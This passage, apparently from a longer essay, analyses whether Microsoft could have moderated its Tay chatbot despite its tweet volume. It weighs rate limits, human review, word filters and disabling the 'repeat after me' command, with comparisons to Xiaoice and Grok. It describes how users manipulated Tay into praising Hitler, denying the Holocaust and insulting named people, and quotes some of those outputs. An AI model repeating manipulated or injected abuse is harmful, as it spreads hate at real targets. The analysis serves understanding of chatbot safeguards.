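Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet less. The technology entrepreneur Azeem Azhar said at the time, in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, that the company could have created a blacklist, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check Tay's tweets by hand at first, "even if that had meant slower responses". The last suggestion answers the argument from volume, because Microsoft could have limited Tay to the number of tweets moderators could approve, even if that was only 50 a minute.

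Twitter's ordinary rules would have kept Tay far below 96,000 tweets. A Twitter help page archived in January 2021 gives a limit of 2,400 tweets a day, divided into smaller limits for periods of about half an hour. An older version, which a blog copied as *Current Twitter Limits* (2010), gives 1,000 a day. The limit in March 2016 is uncertain, since neither page dates from then. Tay posted 40 times the daily limit if it was already 2,400, or 96 times if it was still 1,000.

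Either way, Twitter must have exempted Tay or failed to enforce the rule. This doesn't depend on the 96,000 figure being right. An even division of 2,400 tweets over the day allows 50 per half hour, and the saved archive has 277 in a single minute. An exemption would mean that somebody arranged for Tay to post at a rate that Twitter normally prevented. It is unclear who did so, or whether they discussed moderation. (The present limit is lower still for unverified accounts. X allows them 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, and at its average rate Tay would have used up the replies in two minutes.)

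At 2,400 tweets a day, one person could have read everything Tay posted. Reading a day's tweets at ten seconds each would have taken six hours and 40 minutes.

A bot limited to 2,400 tweets would have been a very different experiment, however. If Shulman's estimate of 122,000 tweets mentioning Tay is right, it could have answered about one in fifty. In his apology, as Rivas and colleagues quote it, Peter Lee said that the team expected Tay to improve through "increased interaction" and saw Twitter as the logical place to find a "massive group of users". The volume had a purpose, but Microsoft could have built up to it over several days or weeks.

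Microsoft could have limited who got a reply. Dubbin's bot answered only its followers, who had in effect agreed to hear from it. This would have helped less with Tay, because it had over 50,000 followers by the next day and anyone who wanted to abuse it could have followed it first. But Microsoft could also have admitted people in batches, or allowed each person only a few replies an hour.

Microsoft may have limited how often individual users could get replies from Tay. During its accidental return on 30 March, Tay repeated the line "You are too fast, please take a rest". Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that this was a message for users who wrote to the bot too often. There is no sign of how strict any such limit was on the first day. If Microsoft caused the sharp drop in Tay's rate on the evening of the 23rd, that would be better evidence that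 it could control the volume.

### What software could have checked

The argument is weakest when applied to moderation in general rather than to human review. A program can check a tweet against a list of banned words in a tiny fraction of a second, so it can easily handle five tweets a second. The success of this kind of check depends on how well the filter works, not on the number of tweets.

In the same apology, Lee wrote that Microsoft's team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering" and had stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Some reporting seems to contradict him. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that Microsoft had apparently set up no automatic word filters, not even for racial slurs or ordinary swear words. The Verge said that filtering seemed to have gone "out the window" once Tay was live.

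These accounts may describe different filters. Microsoft said on its website that it had filtered the data used to build Tay, which would not affect what users taught the bot later. A filter can also block certain subjects in users' messages or certain words in the bot's replies. Lee did not say which of these he meant.

Tay had prepared answers on at least one sensitive subject. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), Caroline Sinders wrote that Microsoft had given Tay specific responses about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, but none for terms such as rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming. Sinders designed and tested chatbots professionally but did not work on Tay. New America repeats the point about Garner, citing her.

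Microsoft may have closed the gap over Gamergate during the day. Tay gave several users almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, and a Washington Post reporter suspected that staff had begun to edit the bot's answers. Rivas and colleagues state as fact that the team edited tweets, and say that some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. If this is right, Microsoft was moderating Tay one subject at a time while it ran, at the volume that supposedly made moderation impossible.

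Turning off "repeat after me" would have been the most useful single change, because the command let a stranger choose every word of a tweet. MIT Technology Review said on 24 March that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments. The command may not have been a deliberate feature that Microsoft could switch off, but ignoring any message containing the phrase would have had nearly the same effect.

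The change might also have protected Tay's other replies. Rivas and colleagues say that the bot learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary, and Scherer describes Tay first copying abuse and then producing it unprompted. But none of them had inside knowledge of the software, and users could still have taught Tay the same material through ordinary conversation.

Nobody dictated the four replies below, so turning off "repeat after me" would not have stopped them directly. A word filter could have checked either Tay's reply or the user's message, with different results.

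| Tay's reply | Filter on Tay's words | Filter on the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler" | Stops it, if "hitler" is on the list | Misses it |
| "It was made up", when asked whether the Holocaust happened | Misses it | Stops it, if "holocaust" is on the list |
| The obscene reply about Taylor Swift | Stops it, if "rape" is on the list | Misses it |
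| "caitlyn jenner isn't a real woman" | Misses it | Stops it only if "jenner" is on the list |

Tay's reply about the Holocaust, which New America discusses, best shows the problem. "It was made up" would be a fine answer to a question about a film plot, so a filter that checks only Tay's replies would find nothing to block. MIT Technology Review, drawing on Azhar, suggested that Tay could refuse to engage with words like "Holocaust" and say that it knew nothing about the subject. That would have worked here, but a user could have asked the same question without using the word.

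Slurs are easier. The bot-maker Parker Higgins told Jeong that stopping a bot from using them takes "one more line" of code, according to Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*. The code may be one line, but somebody still has to write the list. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, describe a public filter for Twitter bots that throws out a tweet if any part of it matches a banned string. Its creator, Darius Kazemi, accepted that it would also block "homogenous" and "Pakistan", because he preferred losing harmless words to missing a slur. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this removes a whole country from the bot's conversation. (Banning "rape" in the same way would also block "grape" and "therapeutic".)

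That seems acceptable for an experimental chatbot's first week. Champandard, however, told Popular Science that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem, and that a list of approved replies would defeat the purpose of a bot. He is right that a list cannot catch everything, but one that stopped the Gervais reply and the plainest praise of Hitler would have spared Microsoft much of its embarrassment, even if the Holocaust reply had got through.

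In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, considered the obvious fixes, including banned terms and a human moderator. He said that none of them addressed the underlying problem, that Tay "had no idea what it was saying". He wanted the bot to recognise when somebody was trying to trick it and to say so publicly, which he guessed would shame even the nastiest users into stopping. That seems optimistic about people who were comparing their results on 4chan for fun. Because his objection concerns Tay's lack of understanding, it would apply equally to a bot that sent ten tweets a day.

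A slower bot had failed in a similar way a year earlier. Ingram recalls that Coca-Cola had a bot designed to retweet messages from fans, and that Gawker Media got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

Microsoft's Xiaoice chatbot had tens of millions of users, far more than Tay, and did better. According to Model View Culture, its team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material. A large audience therefore did not by itself rule out screening. The comparison is limited, though. New America points out that Xiaoice operated where speech was more restricted, and its users may have been less inclined to attack it.

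### Why deleting tweets was not enough

The argument from volume is more persuasive about removing tweets after they were posted. Microsoft deleted many offensive tweets, but Ingram reported on the 24th that screenshots of them were still circulating. One came from the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had called a whore. Someone who had just tricked Tay into praising Hitler was ready to take a screenshot at once, so a moderator would have had only seconds to delete the tweet first, which was hopeless at 100 tweets a minute.

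Microsoft could have prevented the screenshots only by checking tweets before they appeared, and using human moderators for this would have slowed the conversation. People on Twitter often wait several minutes for an answer, so a half-minute delay would hardly have spoiled the experience. But an understaffed team could easily have fallen an hour behind, which would have spoiled it. Microsoft could have avoided most of the delay by letting software approve routine replies and sending only doubtful ones to a person.

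Grok is a recent comparison because it also answers people publicly on the same platform. On 8 July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in a series of posts, xAI announced that it was removing them and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI also switched off Grok's public text replies that day and restored them only some days later, so it did not move from removing posts to screening them beforehand without interrupting the live bot. In the announcement, xAI did not explain how the screening worked or how much it would miss.

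It also doesn't prove that Microsoft could have done the same in 2016. Later software was much better at judging a sentence in context, and could probably have recognised "It was made up" as Holocaust denial if given the question too. In 2016, Microsoft would have had to rely on word lists, prepared answers and some human moderators. These would have let some abuse through, but all of them were available when Tay launched.
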